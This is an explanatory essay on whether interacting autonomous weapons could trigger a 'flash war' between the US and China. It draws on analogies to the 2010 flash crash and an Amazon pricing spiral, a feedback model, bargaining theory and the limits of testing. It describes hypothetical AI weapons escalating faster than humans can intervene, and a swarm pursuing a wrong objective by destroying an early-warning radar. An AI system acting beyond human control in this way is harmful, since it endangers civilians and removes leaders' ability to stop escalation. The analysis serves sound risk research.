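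## The case that opposing systems may interact in ways neither side foresaw

Limits on area, time and type of target restrict the errors a single weapon can make on its own. They would have done little to prevent the exchange of missiles in the hypothetical clash over the strait, because both formations stayed in their patrol areas, attacked only enemy military aircraft and followed their programming.

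Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, explains the danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are eventually inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to step in. The staff of a nuclear power station all want it to run safely, but opposing militaries have no such common aim. They also keep their software secret, partly because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Engineers on each side can therefore study only their own half of the system that the two forces form when they meet.

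In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer apply the argument to a crisis in which war has not yet begun. They imagine two swarms deployed close together. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, by evading or by firing before it loses its own aircraft. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a simple malfunction could start the shooting. They argue that nobody can work out or test beforehand everything two such swarms might do to each other, and they limit this claim to opponents that both have autonomous weapons.

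James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, is most concerned with the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), he writes that attempts to calm a crisis could also go wrong. A system programmed to pursue tactical advantage might ignore a conciliatory move or classify it as preparation for an attack. For example, if one side's aircraft pulled back to show restraint, the other side's software might classify the withdrawal as regrouping.

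In all these accounts, the danger is worse because no authority can halt both militaries the way a stock exchange can halt every trader at once. Scharre calls the result a flash war, a conflict in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can stop them. The case that this could happen rests on argument and analogy, since none of these accounts includes an experiment with opposing weapons. Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons, which Scharre considers unrealistic. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Luisa Rodriguez that he expected it would be several decades before machines fought at this speed along a whole front.

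### One exchange, step by step

The hypothetical clash starts with an ambiguous turn. For the first few seconds, turning to get a better view looks the same as starting an attack.

The Chinese software responds automatically with its targeting radars, and its designers had good reason to make it react to weak evidence. Suppose they thought that losing the formation to a surprise attack would be 100 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of an attack and a reaction would save the formation, reacting is worthwhile when

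$$100p>1-p$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 1%. This calculation is sound if the only cost of a false alarm is some fuel and a worse position. It leaves out the American software, which will respond to the reaction.

The American software's rule that targeting radars mean an imminent launch may have been right in nearly every case its designers studied, but the radars in those cases were probably not reacting to someone who had just turned towards them. Here the American turn caused the radars to come on, and the software treats their signals as new evidence of an attack.

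Once the American jets fire, the situation is no longer ambiguous. Any surviving Chinese jets are under attack, and their software correctly classifies the missiles as hostile.

A pilot might have stopped this chain of events by noticing that the radars came on just after the turn. The human operator whom the US Air Force requires for every weapon release might have done the same, but in the invented case jamming had cut the operator off from the jets.

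The combat record contains one short exchange of this type, between two American units. In Iraq in 2003, the radar of a Patriot air-defence battery locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar, but killed no one. According to Scharre, this happened a day after a Patriot had shot down an allied Tornado jet. The incident is limited evidence for a flash war because a person fired the shot and the exchange ended there. But a radar signal was enough to draw fire even between units on the same side.

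Altmann and Sauer also cite the Cold War, when both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. One came from sunlight reflected off clouds, and another from a training tape accidentally loaded into a warning system. Each time, people checked and found the mistake. They had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of a ballistic missile and hours for a bomber, whereas jets already within missile range might have seconds. These cases are good evidence that people can stop a false alarm when they have time, but weaker evidence about interaction, because the alarms came from sunlight and a tape rather than from another machine's reactions.

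### A model of two systems that respond to each other

A simple model can separate two things that the phrase "flash war" runs together, namely whether an exchange grows and how fast it happens. Let $x$ be the level of American activity and $y$ the level of Chinese activity, on some scale that covers aircraft approaching, radars switched on and shots fired. Each side sets its activity to a multiple of what it last saw from the other, plus a baseline:

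$$x_{n+1}=a\,y_n+g,\qquad y_{n+1}=b\,x_{n+1}+h$$

The multipliers $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each system reacts, while $g$ and $h$ are what each side would do if the other did nothing. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson used equations like these to describe arms races.

If one exchange consists of a reaction by each side, combining the two equations gives

$$x_{n+1}=ab\,x_n+(g+ah)$$

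Every exchange therefore multiplies a disturbance by $ab$. If $ab$ is below 1, American activity settles at

$$x^{*}=\frac{g+ah}{1-ab}$$

and if $ab$ is above 1, activity keeps growing.

Suppose $a=1.2$ and $b=0.7$, so that $ab=0.84$, and a lasting fault, such as a jet's radar that will not switch off, raises the American baseline by 1. American activity rises by 1 at first, by a total of 1.84 after one exchange and 2.55 after two, and eventually settles 1/(1 − 0.84) = 6.25 above its original level. If the fault lasted only a moment, its effect would halve about every four exchanges.

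Now suppose a Chinese software update raises $b$ to 0.9 while the American system stays the same. The product is 1.08, so even a momentary disturbance grows by 8% per exchange and doubles in about nine exchanges. The Chinese system's engineers could still fairly call it restrained, because it answers every American move with something smaller.

| Chinese multiplier $b$ (with $a=1.2$) | Product $ab$ | Where a lasting disturbance of 1 ends |
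|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 6.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.83 | 0.996 | 250 |
| 0.90 | 1.08 | grows without limit |

However carefully Chinese engineers measure $b$ in their own tests, they also need $a$ to know whether the pair is stable, and the Americans have the same problem with $b$. Spying might help, but even a precise estimate that put the other side's multiplier between 0.7 and 0.9 would allow for anything from a modest rise in activity to unlimited growth. Real weapons also do not have a single fixed multiplier, and a learned policy might react quite differently to an opponent it had never faced in training.

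The speed of the exchanges determines how long people have to act, though it doesn't change any figure in the table. At 8% per exchange, a disturbance grows about a thousandfold in 90 exchanges. Diplomats would have three months to act during that growth if each exchange took a day, but only three minutes if each took two seconds. Automation also tends to hold the multipliers fixed, whereas an officer who saw the growth could decide to react less strongly.

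Designers who understood all this might still build systems that react strongly. In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Jesse Hamilton and Julian Gould compare the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect. For a system built to win the immediate battle, escalation may likewise be the best immediate move. Competition between the militaries adds to this pressure by encouraging each to delegate more decisions to machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events move faster than human reactions. But Altmann and Sauer report that he conceded it might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more.

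Politics could also raise the multipliers during a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a deliberately extreme fictional scenario in which leaders tighten their drones' automatic red lines to look tough in negotiations, then cannot loosen them without looking weak. The story is not evidence that the rest of the scenario would follow, but the incentive is familiar from ordinary diplomacy.

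### What the model leaves out

An exchange of fire in a real war cannot grow without limit. Four jets carrying two missiles each can fire only eight, however large the product $ab$ is. The missiles also destroy aircraft that would have fired back, so a clash may end within a minute because one formation has been wiped out.

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before anyone corrected it. It depends on the weapon's explosive power, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long the correction takes. He compares weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit at most one radar, but a reusable drone armed with several missiles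 might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it had fired them all.

The potential damage also depends on the number of formations. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, while identical machines can. If one version of the American software interacts unstably with one version of the Chinese software, it will do so wherever the two meet. A single clash between two patrols of four jets can do only limited damage, but twenty such patrols that share warnings with one another could do much more.

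Most weapons also do nothing until a signal crosses a threshold, then respond strongly. A threshold can stop small disturbances from spreading, but it can also make a stable pair of systems dangerous. Suppose the American jets open fire once their activity has risen 5 above its normal level. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.7, the lasting fault would eventually raise their activity by 6.25, and the increase passes 5 on the ninth exchange. A product below 1 therefore guarantees only that activity will eventually level off, and the jets may open fire before it does.

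Orders to stop are a more serious omission. If a time limit, a rule to withdraw or a command from headquarters reduces $b$ to zero, the product is also zero and the loop ends, whatever the other side's system does. The point about a missing common authority therefore matters only if a side that stops alone would suffer badly for it. That is plausible in the middle of a missile exchange, because jets that hold their fire may be shot down. It is less convincing earlier, when both sides are only turning and switching on radars. A side that backed away then might lose only a good position, though a commander who expected an attack would find even that hard to give up.

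### Two booksellers and a biology textbook

Two online booksellers provided a nearly perfect real example of the model in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen found them asking about $1.73 million and $2.2 million on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, as Gawker reported in *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

Eisen, quoted in The Register (2011), worked out the sellers' rules from the daily price changes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen thought bordeebook probably did not own a copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it.

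If the rival's price had stayed still, either rule would have changed its own seller's price once and then left it alone. Together they multiplied the price every day by

$$0.9983\times1.270589\approx1.268$$

so it doubled in just under three days. At that rate $2.2 million becomes $23.7 million in ten days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and the next day profnath's price was back down to $106.23.

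The case supports the central claim about interaction unusually well. Both rules worked as their owners intended, and one always set its price slightly below the other's, yet together they drove prices out of control. The case also shows that even a slow loop can go unnoticed. Starting from a price of about $106, the two rules would take about seven weeks to reach the peak, leaving either owner plenty of time to check.

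The book-pricing example is weaker support for the idea that such loops are hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer, who use the example, note that one of the vendors eventually intervened and that nobody had bought the book. The intervention cost nothing and didn't require the other seller's agreement. A maximum price in either program would have ended the spiral weeks earlier. A price can rise indefinitely without using anything up, but an aircraft has limited fuel and missiles, which impose a maximum even if its designers didn't plan one.

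### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The more famous analogy is the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, though the cause was much messier than that of the textbook's price. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), published that September by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the official account.

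Markets were already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group used a program with a target of 9% of the trading in the contract, according to passages of the official report reproduced by TraderPlanet. Scharre notes that nobody had set it to take price or time into account.

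High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the volume, but their holdings grew by only about 200, FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Such trading raises volume without bringing in new buyers, and a program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells faster as volume rises. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to official figures in Mother Jones (2010).

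At 2:45:28 an automatic safety function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds. The rebound began with this pause, according to preliminary slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010), which show the Dow Jones index of leading shares down 9.16% around its lowest point. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow lost more than 600 points within 15 minutes but closed only 347 down (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

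The official explanation has been in doubt from the start. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported early on that some people in the business doubted its account of contracts passing back and forth. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures trades by the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, classed only 16 traders as high-frequency and found that volume was about double that of the three days before. It concluded that these traders had not set off the crash but had made it worse. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with using automated orders to manipulate the market, and a CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that helped to cause the crash. Scharre thinks that trading algorithms at least worsened the fall, perhaps through unexpected interaction and perhaps because somebody exploited their predictable behaviour.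 Brown, Gould and Hamilton go further than this evidence when they call high-frequency algorithms the main drivers.

The comparison with war holds in several respects. The firms did not know one another's software, their programs reacted to the effects of other programs, and the fall was too fast for people to follow. A war would be worse in one way, because American and Chinese combat software would have little or no experience of each other. Trading programs meet every day, so firms can watch how their competitors behave and adjust. An enemy could also use decoys or feints to provoke a predictable system, much like the suspected manipulation.

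Other differences make a military loop slower and shorter. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a missile takes time to reach its target and can be used only once. It is also unclear how much of the crash came from interaction between trading programs, because it followed a $4.1 billion sale that people had ordered on a bad day for the markets.

The crash differs most from war in how it ended. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by the authorities, but the decisive pause came from the exchange's own safety function. Regulators introduced five-minute halts for any share that moved 10% within five minutes only afterwards, as *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (CNNMoney, 2010) describes. The pause bound everyone who traded in the contract, and governments rather than engineers would have to resolve whether the two militaries could create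 an equivalent.

The five-second pause also worked because it gave waiting buyers time to notice that the contracts were cheap, and they pushed the price back up by buying in their own interest. A pause in missile fire would not by itself give anyone a similar reason to undo what had happened. The exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can reverse the loss of an aircraft or its effect on the government that lost it.

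### Uncertainty about who would win

Even if the machines never met, their unpredictability could affect whether leaders chose to fight. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count aircraft, ships and tanks, and may decide not to start a war based on those numbers. As more military strength comes to depend on software, they can rely less on such counts, because it is very hard to find out whose swarm is better without a fight.

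The standard way to think about this comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose the United States and China dispute something divisible that is worth 100 to each, and each expects to lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both give the United States a 50% chance of winning, it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and will accept any settlement worth at least that much. China also expects 40, so it will concede up to 60. Any American share between 40 and 60 is better for both than war.

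Now suppose each side trusts its own software. The United States puts its chance at 65% and will accept no less than 55. China puts the American chance at 40% and will concede no more than 50. No settlement satisfies both. In general, if $p_U$ is the American estimate of an American victory, $p_C$ is the Chinese estimate of the same thing, $c_U$ and $c_C$ are the expected costs and $V$ is the value of what they dispute, bargaining has no solution when

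$$p_U-p_C>\frac{c_U+c_C}{V}$$

In the example the gap of 0.25 is larger than the 0.20 that the costs of war can cover.

Fearon argued that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a gap like this requires private information and a reason not to share it. Military software fits his account closely. A government that revealed how its swarm worked, to prove it was good, would help the other side defeat it, and a government that only claimed to have a good swarm would have every reason to exaggerate. Scharre also expects some leaders to be overconfident about AI. Fearon's rational leaders would not be, but overconfidence widens the gap in the same way.

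Uncertainty does not have to create a gap, though. Two governments that have no idea how their forces will perform may both put their chances at 50%, which leaves as much room for a bargain as before. If each doubts its own systems more than its opponent's, the room grows. Unpredictable weapons may also make war look more damaging. If the estimates stay at 65% and 40% but fear of an uncontrollable clash raises each side's expected losses to 20, the United States will accept as little as 45 and China will concede as much as 60, so a settlement is possible again.

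The effect on peace therefore depends on whether unpredictable weapons mainly make leaders optimistic about their own or afraid of the losses a war would bring. Johnson likewise thinks that uncertainty about an opponent's AI could encourage caution, but a state cannot easily show before a crisis how much it has handed over to machines, so he thinks the threat could just as well make the crisis more unstable. AI weapons can also reduce the expected losses, since uncrewed forces put fewer soldiers at risk. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues expect this effect to grow as the weapons improve (*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, 2024).

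A large advantage for whoever attacks first would be dangerous even if the two governments disagreed about nothing. Altmann and Sauer think swarms could create one, because they are cheap, put no crew at risk and can attack from many directions at once. If the two sides were fighting over something worth 100, the side that struck first had a 65% chance of winning it, and each side lost 10 by fighting, both governments would expect 55 from attacking first. No division of the 100 could give both that much. Scharre thinks AI might reduce this advantage by helping governments spot preparations for a surprise attack, as American intelligence did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

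## The case that these dangers are overstated

Both arguments so far depend on the assumption that militaries will field weapons they do not understand and give them room to do serious harm. Sceptics tend to question that assumption more than the mechanisms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lays out both sides of the dispute as it applies to nuclear weapons, and much of the reasoning carries over to drones and uncrewed jets. He points out that many warnings about AI depend on states acting against their own obvious interests, especially leaders' interest in controlling escalation.

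### Militaries want weapons that work

Horowitz considers the sceptics' most important point to be that militaries want their systems to work, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well. Besides killing the people on board, a jet that shoots down an airliner wastes a missile and gives the enemy a diplomatic victory. Commanders also cannot plan an operation around a swarm if they cannot predict what it will do. The people who buy and use these weapons therefore have selfish reasons to look for faults, even if they never think about escalation.

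There is some evidence of this caution. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. The Air Force decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber, and in 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Soldiers have been slow to trust new weapons before. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs were mature. Almost a decade ago, survey research suggested that soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

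The best reply is that a military tests a weapon against some measure of success, and that measure can leave out the same things as the proxy. The swarm that attacked the early-warning radar would do very well in a trial that counted silenced radars. The incentive to find faults therefore works well against unreliable weapons but much less well against a reliable weapon with the wrong objective.

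Horowitz considers a related objection, that militaries use computer networks they know have security holes. He answers that a network works well until somebody hacks it, whereas a badly trained algorithm may fail even without an enemy. His answer is fair for a classifier that confuses lorries with tanks. But an unstable interaction between American and Chinese jets looks more like a security hole, because each side's jets would work well until they met the other's.

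### When confidence runs ahead of performance

Horowitz also has a theory of when militaries will be cautious enough. It compares how effective people believe a technology to be, $P(t)$, with how effective it really is, $E(t)$. The important quantity is the gap between them at time $t$:

$$G(t)=P(t)-E(t)$$

Early in a technology's life, people often trust it more than its capabilities justify. They are enthusiastic, few have seen it fail, and those who regard it as a cure-all stop looking for its errors. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period, after people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement over their own when their own is better. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI were especially prone to overconfidence.

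He also cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave people a monitoring task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators.

Disappointment then lowers expectations while the technology keeps improving, so people come to expect less of it than it can do. In this trust gap period, they reject systems that would help them, as the Union generals did. With enough experience, their beliefs come to match reality, in what Horowitz calls the calibrated period.

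A hypothetical example shows how misjudging the software's error rate does harm. Suppose the delay from checking a target does 1 unit of harm, a wrong shot does 20, and a check catches every error. Checking is then worthwhile if the software is wrong more than 5% of the time. Officers who believe it errs 2% of the time will skip the check, but if the true rate is 10%, skipping does an average of 2 units of harm per shot instead of 1. Officers who believe the rate is 10% when it is really 2% will check every target, which does 1 unit of harm each time instead of an average of 0.4.

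Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest at a middle stage of the technology, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to field a system that still has serious flaws. They leave a poor system in the laboratory if they don't trust it, and a very good system seldom fails. He adds that a small trust gap can be useful, because an officer who slightly underrates a good missile-warning system is more likely to question a false alarm.

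Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. The model is also difficult to apply to a US–China war, because calibration comes from experience, and neither military would have experience fighting the other's autonomous systems until the first days of the war. An air force could know exactly how well its jets fly and intercept in exercises and still be badly overconfident about how they would do against Chinese jets.

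### From a clash to a war

Another argument is that a single weapon can do only limited damage, even if it fails completely. An uncrewed jet has limited fuel and missiles, and it cannot call up reserves, send submarines to sea or fire missiles based elsewhere. In the hypothetical exchange over the strait, the two sides could lose at most eight aircraft in total, all uncrewed. A war would follow only if leaders chose to retaliate, selected targets and ordered other forces to attack them. They could instead protest, demand an explanation and keep their aircraft further apart the next day.

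Range and ammunition are physical limits, but governments decide how much authority a weapon has. A government that expects jamming, or fears losing its headquarters, may authorize attacks in advance, for example by letting its ships fire back at any base that launches a missile at them. Officials then make the political decision before the crisis and have to guess what might trigger the order.

Leaders who get to decide may also have poor information about what happened. If the same software fault caused clashes on twenty patrols within minutes, the clashes would look much like a planned attack. A government that called them an accident would have to convince the other side, and Horowitz notes that this is difficult when the cause is software. The argument that the dangers are overstated is strong for an isolated clash, especially if nobody has died, but weaker for many clashes at once or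 the loss of a full airliner.

### Forty years of automated air defence

Sceptics also have historical evidence, which the theory of flash war lacks. Since the 1980s, crews have used automated defences such as Patriot and the Close-In Weapon System in wars and in crowded seas. Some mistakes were fatal, as in Iraq in 2003, but none started a war.

Forty years is a shorter record than it seems, though. Suppose the chance that an automated defence starts a war is the same every year. If that chance were 2%, the probability of forty years without such a war would be

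$$0.98^{40}\approx0.45$$

so the clean record would be unsurprising. Only an annual risk above about 7% would make it really unlikely, with a probability below 5%. Yet a risk of 2% a year adds up to about one in three over twenty years. The record rules out a very high risk but not one that would worry most governments.

The record also comes mostly from weapons that stay near what they protect and fire at approaching targets. It contains little about automated systems reacting to each other's movements, which is how the clash over the strait began. The aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 belonged to the United States and its ally, so neither government had a reason to retaliate.

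A count of wars also leaves out near misses. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, claims that the two countries have already had one. If other evidence supports this claim, it would weaken the argument based on a clean record.

### Fewer mistakes through better sensing

Horowitz points out that people who are tired, angry or undertrained also make deadly mistakes in war, and software does not get tired. An uncrewed jet can wait for a better look at a target, because no pilot will die if it waits too long. Software that spots a missile launch sooner also gives leaders more time to think. Horowitz connects this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning, since people under time pressure rely more on intuition.

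If engineers cut the false-alarm rate of the hypothetical classifier described earlier from 2% to 0.2%, it would flag about 2 harmless aircraft among 1,000 radar tracks instead of about 20. The share of its alarms that are false would drop from two in three to about one in six.

But commanders who trust the better classifier may use it far more widely. If they applied it to 10,000 tracks with the same proportion of hostile aircraft, it would again flag about 20 harmless ones. The enemy will also adapt. In a 2026 report, Zachary Burdette and other researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expect AI to help militaries find targets by combining data from many sensors. They also expect militaries to use AI for more sophisticated deception, which would leave the contest between finding and hiding undecided, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence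 Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

Better sensing helps most with misidentification. It does not correct a wrong objective, as in the early-warning radar case. It also would not have prevented the exchange over the strait, because both sides knew the aircraft were military jets but had to guess what the other side would do next.

### Wars have political causes

Burdette and three RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, make the broadest sceptical argument in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to RAND's own summary, four of the six ways work through what leaders want:

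- AI gives a state a military or economic advantage that convinces its leaders they have a new opportunity for aggression.
- Leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage, and they attack before it can.
- AI makes war cheaper in lives and equipment, so aggression seems less costly.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval at home, and leaders try to deflect the anger abroad.

The other two are closer to the dangers discussed here. AI might start or worsen a crisis by taking military action that nobody intended, through an accident or loss of control. Or decision-support software might give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

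The RAND researchers think none of these dangers is likely to trigger a major war directly, because the restraints on leaders in the past still apply. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis rather than escalate it. Nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further. On this view, a war over Taiwan would come from the dispute about the island's political status, which long predates autonomous jets.

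RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) notes that earlier research suggests uncrewed weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but that the effect remains unclear.

One reply, from psychology, is that people will still make the decisions, but AI could lead them to decide badly. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A war that began this way would still have political causes, but AI would have made it harder for leaders to avoid.

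The safeguards are also less independent of the weapons than they appear. Human oversight is one reason to expect that AI won't cause a war, but jamming could prevent people from overseeing the jets over the strait. And the argument covers only how wars start. If China and the United States went to war over Taiwan for entirely political reasons, their weapons could still hit the wrong targets and make the war larger than either government wanted.

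### Confidence in retaliation, and what it means for China

This argument relies heavily on nuclear deterrence, so it matters whether AI could weaken it. For Horowitz, that depends on a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of this ability can wait and check a warning, but one that fears losing its weapons on the ground has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives, to give local commanders launch permission in advance, or to automate parts of the process. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was designed to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond.

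Horowitz concludes that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. He names Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might feel more tempted to do so, and describes American officials as far from enthusiastic about it. He doesn't place China in either group.

China's nuclear force is growing but has been smaller than the American one, so the theory suggests the temptation was stronger in the past and should now weaken. That holds only if the weapons remain hard to find. In a hypothetical case where China has 200 launchers and expects an attack to destroy 90% of them, it expects 20 to survive. Doubling the force would raise that to 40. But if Chinese planners came to believe that American drones and AI had raised the share destroyed to 97%, they would expect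 only 12 of the 400 launchers to survive.

Horowitz doubts that tracking will improve that much. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to follow all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its forces and strike before the launchers moved. Even tracking Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require a very large number of sensors.

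Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two broader views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist thinks AI may help the side that hides, by acting as a "fog of war machine".

Horowitz's theory, however, depends on what Beijing believes. His point about early overconfidence could apply to an opponent's technology as well as one's own. If Chinese leaders overestimated American AI, they could lose confidence in their nuclear force even though its chances of survival had not changed. American secrecy would make that mistake harder to correct.

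Horowitz argues that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may like algorithms because a launch would then depend on fewer people. He says they might therefore accept more risk, but grants that their wish to control force centrally could also make them wary of machines. China, like the United States, Britain and France, has stated that it will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control those decisions.

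AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the strongest prediction, that decisions to use nuclear weapons will always be political and that AI will not take them over. It also notes that no data exist for training a system to fight a nuclear war. But both points concern only nuclear decisions. A conventional drone could still destroy an early-warning radar, or a mobile launcher that turns out to carry a nuclear missile, and either loss could make Chinese leaders less sure that they could retaliate.

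### What changes once a war has begun

Horowitz concedes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, because militaries have only begun to use it. He also accepts that conventional weapons could cause trouble even if every country used AI safely in its nuclear forces. A government that feared losing a conventional war very quickly might adopt riskier launch rules. In some countries, the same command networks may serve conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one would endanger the other.

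The argument that militaries will be cautious with these weapons is the one that depends most on peace. A military can spend years testing a jet in peacetime, but one that is losing ships and pilots every day has strong reasons to accept a weapon that is merely better than nothing.

On 28 February 2026, during the American war in Iran, missiles hit a school in the city of Minab and killed 156 people. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, relays a Bloomberg report that overreliance on the Maven software was a major factor, together with outdated intelligence about the site. Planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours and had little time to check them. Maven is decision-support software, not a weapon, but if the report is right, a military that wanted its systems to work still skipped the checks that would have caught the error.

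War also removes part of the political barrier. Before a war over Taiwan, a clash between drones could start one only if leaders decided to fight. Once the war had begun, they would already have made that decision and would be deciding how far to go, including whether to attack bases on the Chinese mainland or use nuclear weapons. Arrangements for explaining accidents would also be weaker. Horowitz proposes an agreement to share information about incidents with autonomous systems, but he expects it to work best in peacetime.

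The argument based on physical limits weakens less than the others once a war starts. A jet can carry no more fuel or missiles in wartime than in peacetime, although many more jets would be in the air.

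## Whether testing can reveal the failures before a war

Militaries can find many of an autonomous weapon's faults in simulators and on test ranges, but they cannot test it against the real enemy. American testers can model a Chinese drone from photographs, radar recordings and intelligence. But they do not have the software it will carry when a war starts, and even a stolen copy might be out of date within weeks. Militaries also keep some radar and radio settings, which American doctrine calls wartime reserve modes, secret until a war. An uncrewed jet could have a similar secret setting for how readily it fires. Chinese testers have the same gaps in their knowledge of American weapons.

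How much this matters depends on the failure. Testing a single jet could have revealed that it would shoot down the airliner over the strait, if someone had thought to include an airliner with a dead transponder. Militaries can test their own systems together to find clashes like the one between the Patriot battery and the F-16 in 2003. This is laborious, because a force with 12 types of automated system has 66 pairs to test and must retest 11 of them whenever it updates one type.

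The missile exchange over the strait would be much harder to find in testing, because it depended on how the other side's software reacted. Testers need an opponent that adapts to the weapon, as a real enemy would. They can use pilots or other software as a stand-in, but its behavior is still their guess at how the Chinese system would react, and the Chinese multiplier in the feedback model stays unknown.

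Suppose a weapon completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. Testers can then be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below about $3/n$, so 1,000 clean trials put it below 0.3%. But in a war the enemy may behave in ways that no trial covered. If the probability of that is $u$, and the weapon fails at a rate of $r$ in familiar conditions and $s$ in unfamiliar ones, its overall failure rate is

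$$(1-u)\,r+u\,s$$

With $r=0.003$, $u=0.1$ and $s=0.2$, the overall rate is about 2.3%. A million more clean trials of the same kind would bring $r$ close to zero, but the overall rate would still be 2%. To get below that, testers have to try a wider range of opponents, or engineers have to make the weapon safer when it encounters something new.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A policy learns only from the situations it reaches in training. In self-play, those situations depend on how the policy and its copies play, and as both sides improve they stop making moves that usually lose. A jet trained this way might almost never meet an opponent that flies slowly in circles. If it met one in a war, it would still act, but training would have done little to make that action a good one.

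*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents trained against each other in a small competitive game. After 8,000 rounds, the trained agent won 73.5% of its games against an outside opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 rounds it won only 21.6%, because each agent had specialised in beating the other. Their score against each other stayed near 50% throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

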